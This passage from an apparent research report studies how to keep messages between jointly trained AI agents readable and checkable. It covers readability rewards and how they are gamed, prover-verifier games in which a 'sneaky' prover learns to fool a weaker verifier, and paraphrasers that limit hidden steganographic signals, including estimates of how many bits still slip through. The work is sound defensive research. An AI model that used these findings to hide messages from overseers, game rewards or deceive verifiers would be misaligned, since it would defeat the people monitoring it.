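| Training method | 2WikiMultiHopQA, F1 | Tokens | ARC-C, accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 72.4 / 69.7 | 61.2 / 45.4 | 74.1% / 72.6% | 92.2 / 69.7 |
| Preference training | 66.1 / 63.0 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 74.5% / 74.4% | 97.8 / 81.2 |
| Hybrid | 74.2 / 66.7 | 54.9 / 38.1 | 77.1% / 76.3% | 88.0 / 63.4 |

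Removing the readability term lowered task performance in all six comparisons, though some of the differences are tiny, and usually made the messages shorter. This is probably because the token penalty alone pushed the agents to leave out information, which the readability term counteracted. In one example, a question asked which of two films was newer. Without the term, the first agent sent only "1968" and a guess at the answer. With it, each agent sent a labelled list with the film's title and year, and they answered only afterwards. A person can easily read the list, though it isn't ordinary prose. These figures cover only task success and length, so they do not establish whether people understood the messages better.

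Optima has no obvious successor that trains agents' messages with a readability term. *GlossoGen* (2026) measures how natural messages are by their perplexity under GPT-2, but does not use this as a reward. It averages perplexity over each message and round, and leaves out single-token messages. Excluding them is reasonable for measurement, but in a training reward it would leave the shortest possible codes unpenalized.

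Other researchers have moved away from ordinary language to save tokens or carry more information. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) prompts models to exchange compact symbols, and warns that these may be harder for people to audit. *Learning to Communicate* (2026) questions whether agents should exchange text at all, since turning internal states into words can lose information.

There is even less evidence on judge rewards for messages. In *OPTAGENT* (2025), a language model evaluates the quality of the interaction between agents when improving the system. Telling it to evaluate only correctness reduced performance with five agents and made little difference with three. This suggests that judging communication can help with the task, but it provides little evidence about whether people can read the messages.

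### Gaming the score

Generic text is the simplest way to game a likelihood reward. Suppose the orchestrator writes "please find the relevant information and report back" in every briefing. The sentence has an average log-probability of −1.2 per token, compared with −2.4 for the plain request in the table above, but the system succeeds 33% of the time instead of 80%. Once λ exceeds about 0.39, the generic briefing gets a higher reward than the plain request. Repetition also raises the likelihood reward, because a language model assigns a higher probability to a phrase that has already been repeated. If a sentence averages −2.4 per token the first time and three repeats average −0.3, the whole message averages about −0.8.

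A KL penalty is less prone to this problem. When its reference model is also the scoring model, the two are related by

−KL(π ‖ p_LM) = E[log p_LM(*y*)] + *H*(π)

The entropy *H*(π) is higher when the model varies its text. The likelihood reward lacks this term, so by itself it favors always writing the single most probable message. Suppose the scoring model assigns three phrasings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A writing model that uses them in those proportions gets an average reward of −1.03, while one that always uses the first phrasing gets −0.69. The KL penalty would be 0 for the model that matches the proportions and 0.69 for the one that always uses the first phrasing.

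Lee and colleagues saw a mild version of this narrowing, even though they separately rewarded varied output. With the likelihood reward alone, agent A used 2,438 different English tokens on the development captions, down from 2,867 before joint training. It also produced far too many quotation marks, which are rare in captions but common in the text used to train many language models.

A model can also game a language reward by using just enough of the target language to pass the check. M-Thinker's gate checks the language of a response, and a second reward uses a judge to compare the reasoning with the model's own reasoning in English. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker often wrote poor target-language reasoning full of English and Chinese words. The paper suggests that the model had learned to include only enough of the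 target language to pass the detector. *AdaMame* (2026) found that if a consistency score depends only on the dominant language, a trace can score a perfect 1.0 while switching languages heavily. In its tests, the M-Thinker models mixed languages more often than any other variant, including the starting model, which mixed them in 56.7% of traces. Scoring each line and each word separately makes the reward harder to game in this way.

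A judge can reward polish in the same way. When DeepSeek trained a model using a learned helpfulness reward, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. A judge of clarity could have similar flaws, such as overrating text with headings or confident summaries. Baker and colleagues (2025) warn more generally, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, that training a model to make its reasoning look good may change only how the reasoning looks.

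In a delegating system, the worst outcome is a fluent briefing that contains no instruction. For example, the orchestrator could write a polished paragraph about the importance of accurate cricket records, and the subinstance could add up the extras because it learned to do so in training. All three scores would be high, and so would task success as long as every question asked for extras.

The clearest warning sign is a wording score that keeps rising while success with an untrained receiver stays flat or falls. Others appear in the logs:

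- Briefings for different questions become nearly interchangeable. To check, the developer can give subinstances briefings written for other questions. If success barely changes, the briefings were doing little work.
- The number of different words per thousand briefings falls, or stock phrases and punctuation multiply.
- A language model or judge that played no part in training gives a less favorable verdict than the one behind the reward.
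- Names, dates and numbers disappear while the grammar improves, as "black" did from the jacket.

If these signs appear, raising λ will usually make them worse, because it increases the pressure to maximize the same flawed score. The developer should first lower λ, or cap the score at the level that good human-written briefings reach, so that the system gains nothing from exceeding it.

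## Rewarding messages that a weaker model can check

A report can be easy to read and still be wrong. Suppose one subinstance reports only that a cricket match had 34 extras, while another names the scorecard, gives the extras for each innings (20 and 14) and adds them up. Both reports would earn about the same reward for wording, but only the second lets a weaker model or a hurried person check whether the number is right. A developer can reward checkable text like this by training a small model, the verifier, to judge correctness, and rewarding the model that writes the text, the prover, when the verifier accepts it.

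The writer may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Prover-verifier games, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, counter this by also training a writer to fool the verifier. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to models from the GPT-4 family. Their experiment and its 2026 successor tested solutions to school mathematics problems, not messages between jointly trained models.

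### What makes a solution checkable

Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties:

- *Completeness:* the prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness:* no prover from the same family of models can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution.

Soundness separates checkable text from text that merely reads well. In one deceptive solution from the experiment, two flatmates share the cost of painting three rooms. The solution correctly adds the areas to get 1,150 square feet, then divides by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concludes that they need four gallons instead of three, and that each owes $100 instead of $75. The explanation is clear throughout, and only a reader who redoes the division will notice the error.

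Real models satisfy neither property perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues aimed for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that rarely accepts wrong solutions under a limited set of attacks.

### The game, round by round

They combined GSM8K with 100,000 synthetic problems, and used half of the data to train the prover and half to train the verifier. One large model played both kinds of prover, depending on its prompt. In the helpful role it had to solve the problem and explain the solution. In the sneaky role it had to introduce a subtle flaw that changed the answer. Each round had four steps:

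1. *Collect solutions.* The researchers sampled solutions from the starting prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. *Train the verifier.* It compared correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and learned to give the correct one a higher score.
3. *Train the prover.* Reinforcement learning rewarded it for solutions that suited its role and convinced the verifier, with a small KL penalty.
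4. *Stop.* In the main experiment, the round ended when wrong solutions from the sneaky role scored as high as correct ones from the helpful role. The new solutions then joined the verifier's training data.

Both models started each round from their original weights. Only the verifier's training data changed, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next.

To compute the reward, the researchers subtracted the average verifier score for a batch of solutions from each solution's score. If the result was positive, it became the reward when the solution suited the role, and its negative became the reward when the solution did not. Every other solution got −1. This invented batch shows the rewards in each role:

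| Solution | Verifier score minus average | Correct? | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | Yes | +2 | −2 |
| B | +1 | No | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| D | −2 | No | −1 | −1 |

Solution C is correct, but in the helpful role it gets the same penalty as the wrong solutions because the verifier gave it a low score. This probably lowers accuracy somewhat.

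Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. A solution received its verifier score if its correctness matched its role, and −2 otherwise. Training went worse with this reward. They suspect that the two roles quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Even a very small classifier could identify a solution's role throughout that training, whereas with the preferred reward it did little better than chance by the last round.

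### The legibility tax

Training the prover on correctness alone gave the highest accuracy, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible while still reaching the right answer. Checkability training kept the solutions coherent, and the helpful prover's accuracy rose over the rounds but did not reach the level of correctness-only training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 80% for correctness-only training and 60% for checkability training, a difference called the legibility tax. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that checkability training achieved half the gain of correctness-only training, which would put the starting accuracy at about 40%.

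The researchers tested whether people could check the solutions by giving 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each one, without a calculator or paper. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgments. People made nearly twice as many errors on the solutions most heavily optimized for correctness as on less optimized ones. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end they judged its solutions as accurately as those of the starting model. The prover had not been trained on human judgments of clarity, so this is good evidence that text a small model can check may also be easier for people to check.

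The size of the legibility tax is less certain. The researchers note that they could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, at a less accurate but more legible checkpoint. The 45-second limit also penalizes long solutions, so some of the extra human errors may be due to length rather than obscurity. The evidence that people found sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds is weaker still. It comes from a pilot in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

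*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), which also studied the reasoning of single models, found a milder effect. Training on correctness alone lowered legibility by 2.1 points from the base model, while training the model to rely on its stated reasoning raised it by 1.5 points. The scores use Emmons and colleagues' legibility scale, which doesn't measure whether a reader could catch errors.

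### How weak the verifier should be

The main verifier had a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Training went similarly with verifiers that had up to about a sixtieth, but failed with the smallest and largest verifiers.

Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. In one sample, the problem asked for the age of a girl's father, which was 45. The prover wrote repeatedly that it would define "useful concepts", then answered that he had paid 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all, so the prover learns to write whatever happens to raise the score.

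When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high, but the solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Another likely reason is that a verifier able to solve the problem can compare the prover's answer with its own, so the prover gains little by showing its work. The researchers could not rule out poorly chosen training settings in either case.

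Between these extremes, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards to attack each verifier. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until a late round.

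In a delegating system, the easiest verifier to use would be another copy of the orchestrator, but this is the equal-sized case that failed. A model a thousand times smaller, however, may be unable to follow a research report. To choose a size, a developer could test each candidate on the subtask, first alone and then with a good human-written report to check. A suitable verifier would do well only with the report.

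### Separating the solver from the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could find the answer and another could write the legible version. Kim and Lee built this system and call it a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. A translator then rewrites the solver's work as a solution that a verifier can check. They train the translator using the verifier's scores, which distinguishes it from an untrained paraphraser.

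The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it must keep the solver's final answer, even when that answer is wrong. It earns a positive reward only when the answer is right and the verifier rates the explanation as more convincing than average. In the sneaky role, it receives the true answer and must argue for a different one.

Kim and Lee study equilibria in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translators respond as well as they can. They prove that a set of strategies is such an equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers, the verifier accepts every correct translation, and no incorrect solution can fool the verifier.

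The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful explanation, because it places no limit on the verifier's ability. The proof relies on there being a verifier that classifies every solution perfectly. With that verifier, a translator could write only the final answer and still meet all three conditions. In practice, explanations are necessary because the verifier is too weak to do without them, and the theorem does not establish that such a verifier can reach the equilibrium.

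For the experiment, they used Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, with 16,000 school mathematics problems and eight rounds of training. They then tested on 1,024 further problems:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Trained solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game, reproduced | 22.3% |

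The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the two systems necessarily had nearly the same accuracy. This shows that the translator preserved accuracy, but not that it made the answers easier to check. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier improved. Kim and Lee did not run a human study.

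The 22.3% is also a poor estimate of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee's reproduction used different models, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm and a different verifier loss, and they stopped it at the fourth round. They acknowledge that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its explanation, which may have been another main cause of its low accuracy.

One of Kim and Lee's own samples casts doubt on the improvement in legibility. In the problem, a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. The untrained translator shows 42 + 126 = 168. By the eighth round, the faithful translator gives 42 and 126, then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two numbers but states the answer as 126. Kim and Lee describe the trained faithful version as getting straight to the point, but the verifier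 has to do the missing addition itself to tell the two solutions apart. A developer who trains a translator should therefore check that it keeps the steps a reader needs, not just that its text gets shorter.

A translator could rewrite a subinstance's report without changing how the subinstance searches. However, "faithful" here means only that the final answers match, so the translator could replace the solver's method with a cleaner argument for the same answer. The new argument may be enough for checking the answer, but it would mislead someone who reads the report to learn what the subinstance did.

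### Two checks for delegated work

These experiments show that training can make a finished solution easier to check. They did not measure whether a model divides a task well, whether a receiver follows a briefing, or whether a new partner could use the same message. The design below extends the published work to delegation and has not been tested in joint training.

The first check is whether a subanswer meets its briefing. A verifier reads the briefing, the report and the evidence the report cites, then gives a score that contributes to the subinstance's reward. A sneaky subinstance tries to write incorrect reports that the verifier will accept.

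The second check is whether correct answers to all the briefings would together solve the task. A verifier reads the original question and the briefings before any subinstance starts, and its score contributes to the orchestrator's reward. A sneaky orchestrator tries to divide the task in a way that leaves a hidden gap.

Both checks could catch the invented private code in which "list the run-outs" means "add up the extras", because a total of the extras isn't the list that the briefing requests, and that list wouldn't answer a question about extras. But the labels used to train the verifiers must follow the ordinary meaning of the briefings. If the developer labels every message from a successful attempt as correct, the verifiers will learn the private code too. People, or an outside model they have tested, should therefore label a sample of briefings and reports.

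*Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the first check that involves no training. GPT-4.1 divided each task into subtasks and wrote criteria for checking each subtask's answer, either as Python tests or as instructions for a model acting as judge. GPT-4o-mini did the subtasks without seeing the overall task. On mathematics olympiad problems, this system got 41.2% right, compared with 29.0% for a version whose judge had only the subtask instructions as its criterion. On a set of hard programming tasks, the figures were 40.5% and 28.4%.

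The criteria still missed many errors. Wrong results passed on 55.4% of the olympiad problems and 23.0% of the programming tasks. If these are shares of all problems, as they appear to be, then most of the wrong olympiad answers passed, since the system got 58.8% of those problems wrong. Newer models might write better criteria, but the planner wrote both the criteria and the division of the task, so it could easily overlook the same thing in both.

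The first check also needs the right scope. In *SheetMind* (2025), a system for editing spreadsheets, a checker tested whether the workbook now satisfied a subtask. It marked correct intermediate steps as failures because later steps were still undone. Too little context can instead lead a checker to accept an error. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a judge that saw only the second step of an algebra problem accepted −2 as part of the answer, although substituting it into the original equation would have shown that it was wrong.

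Formal mathematics has an exact version of the second check. *Hilbert* (2025) and *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) use Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. A model splits a theorem into smaller claims, leaves their proofs blank, and proves the theorem assuming the claims hold. Lean can confirm that the theorem follows from the claims before anyone has proved them, but this does not confirm that the claims are provable. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) shows the same gap in programming by example, where one method called for a step that no single available operation could produce.

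For ordinary tasks, a developer could start with the criteria that human reviewers apply in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers. Every subgoal must contribute to the goal, no two may substantially overlap, and together they must define the whole goal. The verifier can test the last criterion by looking for two situations in which every subanswer would be the same but the right final answer would differ. If it finds such a pair, the briefings don't contain enough information to determine the final answer.

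*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) gives a formula that shows why the first check cannot replace the second. When there is only one level of division, it becomes

accuracy = P(good division) × P(correct merging) × product of the subtask accuracies

Suppose the orchestrator divides 80% of tasks well, merges the reports correctly 95% of the time, and delegates five subtasks, each answered correctly 98% of the time. The overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98⁵, or about 69%. Answering every subtask correctly would raise it only to 76%.

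### Correct subanswers to the wrong subtasks

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) describes several ways for a review of software subscriptions to go wrong even though each step looks sensible. This invented example combines two of them. A company wants to save $1,000 a month without disrupting any tool that it keeps, and the orchestrator sends out three briefings:

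| Briefing | Report | First check |
|---|---|---|
| List every subscription and its monthly cost | 14 tools, including a survey tool ($400) and a file-transfer tool ($650) | Pass |
| Count employee logins to each tool over 90 days | Survey tool 3, file-transfer tool 0, all others above 200 | Pass |
| Find which contracts the company can cancel this month | The survey and file-transfer tools | Pass |

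The orchestrator recommends cancelling both tools to save $1,050. But the billing system, which the company is keeping, uses an automated account to send its invoices through the file-transfer tool, so the invoices stop after the cancellation.

Every report is accurate and the messages have a clear subtask structure, but the division omits a question that the task depends on.

The second check can reveal the omission before any work starts. All three reports would be the same for a company where no other tool uses the file-transfer tool and one where the billing system does, but only the first company can safely cancel it. In a fourth briefing, the orchestrator could ask which tools exchange data with each candidate for cancellation. It would then keep the file-transfer tool and look for the remaining $600 elsewhere.

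A task reward might also penalize this attempt if the grader noticed the missing invoices. But a plain shared reward would penalize the three accurate reports along with the faulty division. The second check applies the penalty to the briefings.

### What the game costs to run

A small verifier takes little computation to run, but the repeated rounds take a lot. Because the prover returns to its original weights each time, five rounds take about as much computation as five ordinary reinforcement-learning runs of the same length. Half of the attempts go to the sneaky role. Delegated attempts add more computation, since each one may involve many subinstances and web searches. The second check takes less because it needs only the briefings.

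Sharing weights between the helpful and sneaky provers saves memory, but it trains the deployed network to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues saw the helpful prover's accuracy fall at the end of each round and suggested the shared weights may be the cause. A developer should probably train the sneaky prover as a separate model and leave it out of the deployed system.

The verifier also has to judge a writer that changes during training. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) notes that a verifier's feedback influences the reasoning it will later judge. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a prover for the verifier's score regardless of correctness, it learned to exploit the verifier until its accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier delayed this in later rounds, but the pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions.

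A developer should therefore keep testing the verifier on the current writer's natural mistakes, because planted errors can make it look better than it is. Roytburg and colleagues measured how well small models detected wrong reasoning using F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged errors that were real. For GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics, F1 was 0.83 on planted errors and 0.47 on natural ones, though the natural errors came from harder problems. Existing reward models are also poor substitutes for a trained verifier, since their scores barely correlated with how useful a trace was to weaker models.

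Both games need known answers to label solutions as correct or incorrect. This is the hardest requirement to meet, because many delegated tasks, such as writing a market report, have no single right answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on tasks with known answers will carry over to other tasks, but they did not test this.

The second check could partly avoid the problem, because labelling a division doesn't require the final answer. A developer could take complete divisions written by people, remove one briefing from each, and have a person confirm that the remaining briefings no longer cover the task. Each original and its shortened version would give the verifier one sufficient and one insufficient example. These omissions are still planted, so the developer should add natural ones from the orchestrator's own attempts as people find them.

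## Passing messages through a paraphraser

A paraphraser is a separate model that rewrites each message before the receiver sees it, whereas a reward for wording or checkability scores a message after it is written. The developer keeps the paraphraser's weights fixed throughout training, unlike those of Kim and Lee's translator. If the sender and receiver have come to rely on an unusual phrase, the paraphraser removes it, so they earn reward mainly through content that the paraphraser could interpret and restate.

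Most of the evidence on paraphrasing concerns the answers and reasoning of single models. One study rewrote messages between agents that had not been trained together. Another trained a writer and a reader jointly, but used paraphrasing only to test them.

### Where the paraphraser sits

In a delegating system, an exchange would have five steps:

1. The orchestrator writes a briefing.
2. The paraphraser rewrites it, and the subinstance receives only the new version.
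3. The subinstance does its work and writes a report.
4. The paraphraser rewrites the report, and the orchestrator receives only the new version.
5. A grader scores the final answer, and the developer updates the orchestrator and the subinstance on the text that each of them wrote. The paraphraser's text plays no part in the update.

If the paraphraser handles only briefings, the reports can still drift. Shared files and any other route between the instances need the same treatment.

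Suppose the orchestrator uses the choice between "search the archive" and "look through the archive" as a private signal. A paraphraser that outputs each phrase half the time, whichever one it receives, removes the signal completely. If it keeps the original phrase 60% of the time, the choice carries about 0.03 bits of information instead of 1.

Paraphrasing messages could also discourage unreadable language. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) makes this argument for the reasoning of single models. If a model's text drifts into language the paraphraser can't understand, the rewritten version loses content and performance falls. Training should then favor text that the paraphraser can follow.

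This argument assumes that the paraphraser isn't trained on the shared reward. If the developer updated it on task success, it could learn to preserve the private wording or to solve part of the task itself. Training it on a separate objective is less risky. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter paraphraser to remove hidden information from reasoning traces. The reward is higher when the paraphrase is about equally useful to the intended receiver and to an outside model, and it includes a penalty if the receiver does worse than with the original. The model that wrote the traces was not trained against this paraphraser, so the experiment doesn't show how a writer would adapt.

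### How much private information survives

*Preventing Language Models from Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) introduces a way to measure how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. A program built on a language model answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. The paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a second program tried to recover the string. A judge compared the quality of the answers before and after rewriting.

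In most tests, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote them. Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to read the hidden information and preserve it. If the second program recovered an *n*-bit string exactly in a fraction *f* of cases, they estimated the surviving information as

*C* = *n* − *f* log₂(1/*f*) − (1 − *f*) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *f*))

Random guessing recovers a 4-bit string once in 16 attempts, which gives *C* = 0. Recovering the string half the time gives about 1.05 bits.

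Before their answers were rewritten, some of the programs hid several bits in each answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Rewriting almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. The conclusion assumes a context-aware paraphraser, which also sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to it, and a penalty for suspicious-looking answers.

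At that rate, a 4-kilobyte briefing (roughly 700 words) could carry 12 hidden bits, enough to select one of 4,096 prearranged options. Sixteen such briefings could carry 192 bits. This is far too little for long hidden reasoning, but choosing between two private subtasks takes only one bit, and choosing among sixteen takes four. The limit therefore protects much less against hidden subtask structure than against elaborate hidden plans.

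The average can also hide rare cases in which a whole message gets through. If a 30-bit string survives intact in 5% of answers and is lost in the rest, the average is only about 1.2 bits. The calculation for 4 kilobytes assumes that the rate found in answers of about 1 kilobyte holds for longer texts.

More importantly, Roger and Greenblatt tested simple, hand-built programs rather than models trained against the paraphraser. Schulz cites a 2024 experiment by Mathew and colleagues in which two language models explicitly trained to communicate secretly past a paraphraser could still do so under enough optimization pressure. The limit of three bits per kilobyte found in the earlier tests may therefore not hold under joint training.

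Even when the answers hid nothing, rewriting them reduced performance by 8% on a varied set of instructions. It reduced performance only slightly on mathematics questions, where the context-aware paraphraser kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. At 2023 prices and speeds, rewriting added about 5% to the price of GPT-4's answers and 50% to the time they took. The delay would matter less in a delegating system whose subinstances spend most of their time searching.

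### Keeping numbers, names and code intact

The loss can be much larger when agents work together. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports tests in ChatDev, a system in which agents build software by exchanging messages. Of 40 attempts, ten at each of four programs, 15 succeeded fully without rewriting, 4 with ordinary paraphrasing and 3 with context-aware paraphrasing. These agents had not been trained jointly, so the paraphraser most likely damaged useful content rather than breaking a private code.

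Even a low paraphrasing error rate adds up over many messages. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), GPT-4.1 reworded 400 responses, keeping as little of the original wording as possible. A second model marked 9 of them, or 2.25%, as potentially invalid. At that rate, and with independent errors, an attempt with five briefings and five reports has a 20% chance of containing at least one faulty message. With 16 of each, the chance is 52%.

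Replacing names can lower performance more than rewording actions. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested agents trained by reinforcement learning in ScienceWorld, a simulated environment for science tasks. The agents scored 50.9 with the original instructions, 50.4 to 52.2 with reworded actions, and 29.9 with synonyms for object names. If a briefing asks for a "scorecard" and the archive uses that word, the paraphraser should keep it.

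For mathematics questions, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives a procedure that developers could adapt. The prompt requires the paraphraser to keep every number and formula unchanged and not to add or remove constraints, entities or units. A program then checks that the original and the paraphrase contain the same numbers, each the same number of times. If they don't, the paraphraser tries again.

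A paraphraser can also accidentally do part of the receiver's task. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) audited 400 paraphrased questions and found that paraphrasing rarely changed their meaning. But one paraphrase replaced "five pen pals and stopped writing to two" with "the remaining 3", which completed a step of the calculation. In a cricket report, the same mistake would turn innings totals of 20 and 14 into 34, leaving the orchestrator unable to check the addition. A number check could catch this if it also recognizes numbers written as words.

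A stricter method replaces each number, name and block of code with a placeholder, paraphrases the surrounding text and then restores the originals. But the protected items bypass the paraphraser, so they may still carry private information. One compromise is to protect only names and numbers that already appear in the question or the collected evidence. Code is harder, because a weak paraphraser may not know whether it can safely reorder two function calls. Roger and Greenblatt suggest code standards that leave the writer fewer choices.

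### Choosing one paraphraser or several

A weak paraphraser is less likely to preserve a private code but more likely to garble a technical briefing. A strong one makes fewer mistakes, but it may accurately paraphrase compressed text that people can't read, and then the reward would do little to discourage such text. The developer can test candidates on good human-written briefings and choose the weakest one whose paraphrases preserve the requested work.

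If there is only one paraphraser, the trained models may adapt to the way it rewords messages. Choosing a paraphraser at random for each message from several unrelated models makes this harder. It adds little computation per message, but the developer has to keep more models available. It is worth keeping at least one paraphraser out of training and using it only for tests.

Schulz describes a related design suggested by the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. A "Mind" reads a question and writes out its reasoning, a frozen paraphraser produces several versions of that reasoning, and a "Mask" reads the question and one of the versions before answering. The Mind and the Mask both learn from the quality of the answer. This resembles joint training of an orchestrator and a subinstance, except that a subinstance usually doesn't see the original question and so depends more on the message.

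### Rewriting in training, in use or both

Schulz gives reasons for three arrangements, which the table applies to messages.

| During training | During use | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | Same paraphraser | Discourages language that the paraphraser can't understand | The models may learn what gets through it |
| None | Paraphraser | If success holds up, private wording is probably unimportant | Nothing discourages drift during training |
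| One paraphraser | A very different one | A code suited to the first may fail with the second | The second may damage legitimate content |

Schulz recommends the third arrangement if training without a paraphraser leads to encoded reasoning. He hopes it will work but isn't certain, since a code that survives one paraphraser may also survive another.

Task success usually falls somewhat when a developer adds a new paraphraser, so the drop needs a baseline. Suppose rewriting messages lowers success by 15 points for the trained system and by 5 points for the starting checkpoint. About 5 of the 15 points may then come from ordinary paraphrasing errors. The other 10 probably arose because training made the system more dependent on particular wording.

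*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) trained single models to encode their reasoning or to show other faults, and found that signs of these faults emerged at different rates. This test too therefore needs to be repeated throughout training.

### Would the models just write longer messages?

Critics of paraphrasing argue that it restricts all information in a message, not just hidden information. The models could respond by writing longer messages until they conveyed as much as before. If the developer then penalized length to stop them, the penalty alone might be what keeps the messages readable, which would make the paraphraser unnecessary.

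Defenders of paraphrasing reply that it affects hidden content more than open content. Because paraphrasing changes the exact wording, any hidden content has to depend on the message's ideas, which must also form a plausible briefing. Hidden reasoning that takes many steps would be hard to fit into such a briefing, because the writer doesn't know in advance where the reasoning or the briefing will lead.

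The reply is fairly convincing for long hidden reasoning. Extra length is also easy to notice, because at 3 bits per kilobyte, another 30 hidden bits would take 10 kilobytes of text. But the paraphraser doesn't affect habits that training has built into the models, such as always adding up the extras, since those require no message.

Longer messages may just mean that the orchestrator has learned to spell out details that the paraphraser used to lose. To find out, the developer can remove the added sentences and see whether an untrained receiver does worse.

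### Evidence from joint training

Paraphrasing has been used as a test since at least *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which rewrote increasing portions of single models' reasoning and found little sign that the exact wording carried hidden steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) is a much closer comparison for messages. It trained two copies of a Claude model together. One copy, the writer, receives an activation, a list of numbers representing part of a model's internal state, and describes it in words. The other, the reader, tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The writer is trained by reinforcement learning to make the reconstruction more accurate, while the reader is trained directly to reduce its error.

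After training, the reader's accuracy fell only slightly when the descriptions were paraphrased or translated into French, or when their bullet points were reordered. This drop did not grow as training continued, which suggests that the pair relied little on exact wording, even though it had trained without a paraphraser. The researchers credit the earlier supervised training, in which both models learned from ordinary summaries. In early experiments without that stage, some runs produced garbled text while reconstruction improved.

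The writing still got steadily worse, and the descriptions contained many false claims throughout. Text can therefore survive paraphrasing even if it is inaccurate and becoming less pleasant to read. If a paraphraser had been placed between the two models, it might have hidden the decline by turning poor sentences into good ones, so developers should measure the readability of the original messages as well as the rewritten ones.

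A 2026 forum post proposes adding one or more unrelated paraphrasers to this training loop. A private convention would then have to survive rewriting by models that don't share the pair's habits. The post acknowledges that paraphrasing would become less reliable as a test once the pair had trained with it. It reports no experimental results.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a writer and a reader with a paraphraser between them and reported task success, message length and readability. Schulz notes that researchers have tested few of the techniques proposed for preventing encoded reasoning. The benefit of using a paraphraser during training has therefore been argued but not shown. A fair test would compare otherwise identical runs with and without the paraphraser on all three measures and on task success with a new reader.

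### Clear requests for the wrong subtask

A paraphraser that preserves a message's meaning cannot remove what the writer conveys by choosing what to say. In the invented cricket case, rewording "list the run-outs" would remove a private meaning attached to that exact phrase, but not one attached to every request for run-outs.

The two-message game gives the same result. Suppose the paraphraser accidentally reverses the meaning of a message with probability ε, which is below one half. The slopes of success become

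(1 − 2ε)(2*b* − 1) for the sender, and (1 − 2ε)(2*a* − 1) for the receiver

The paraphraser makes both slopes smaller but doesn't change their signs, so a pair that was moving towards reversed meanings will still reach them, only more slowly. The partner-swap test is therefore still necessary even when every message passes through a paraphraser.

Clearer wording also doesn't improve how the task is divided. In the software-subscription example, a paraphraser could make all three briefings clearer without adding the missing question about which tools exchange data. It receives one briefing at a time, so it can't judge whether the answers together would solve the task.

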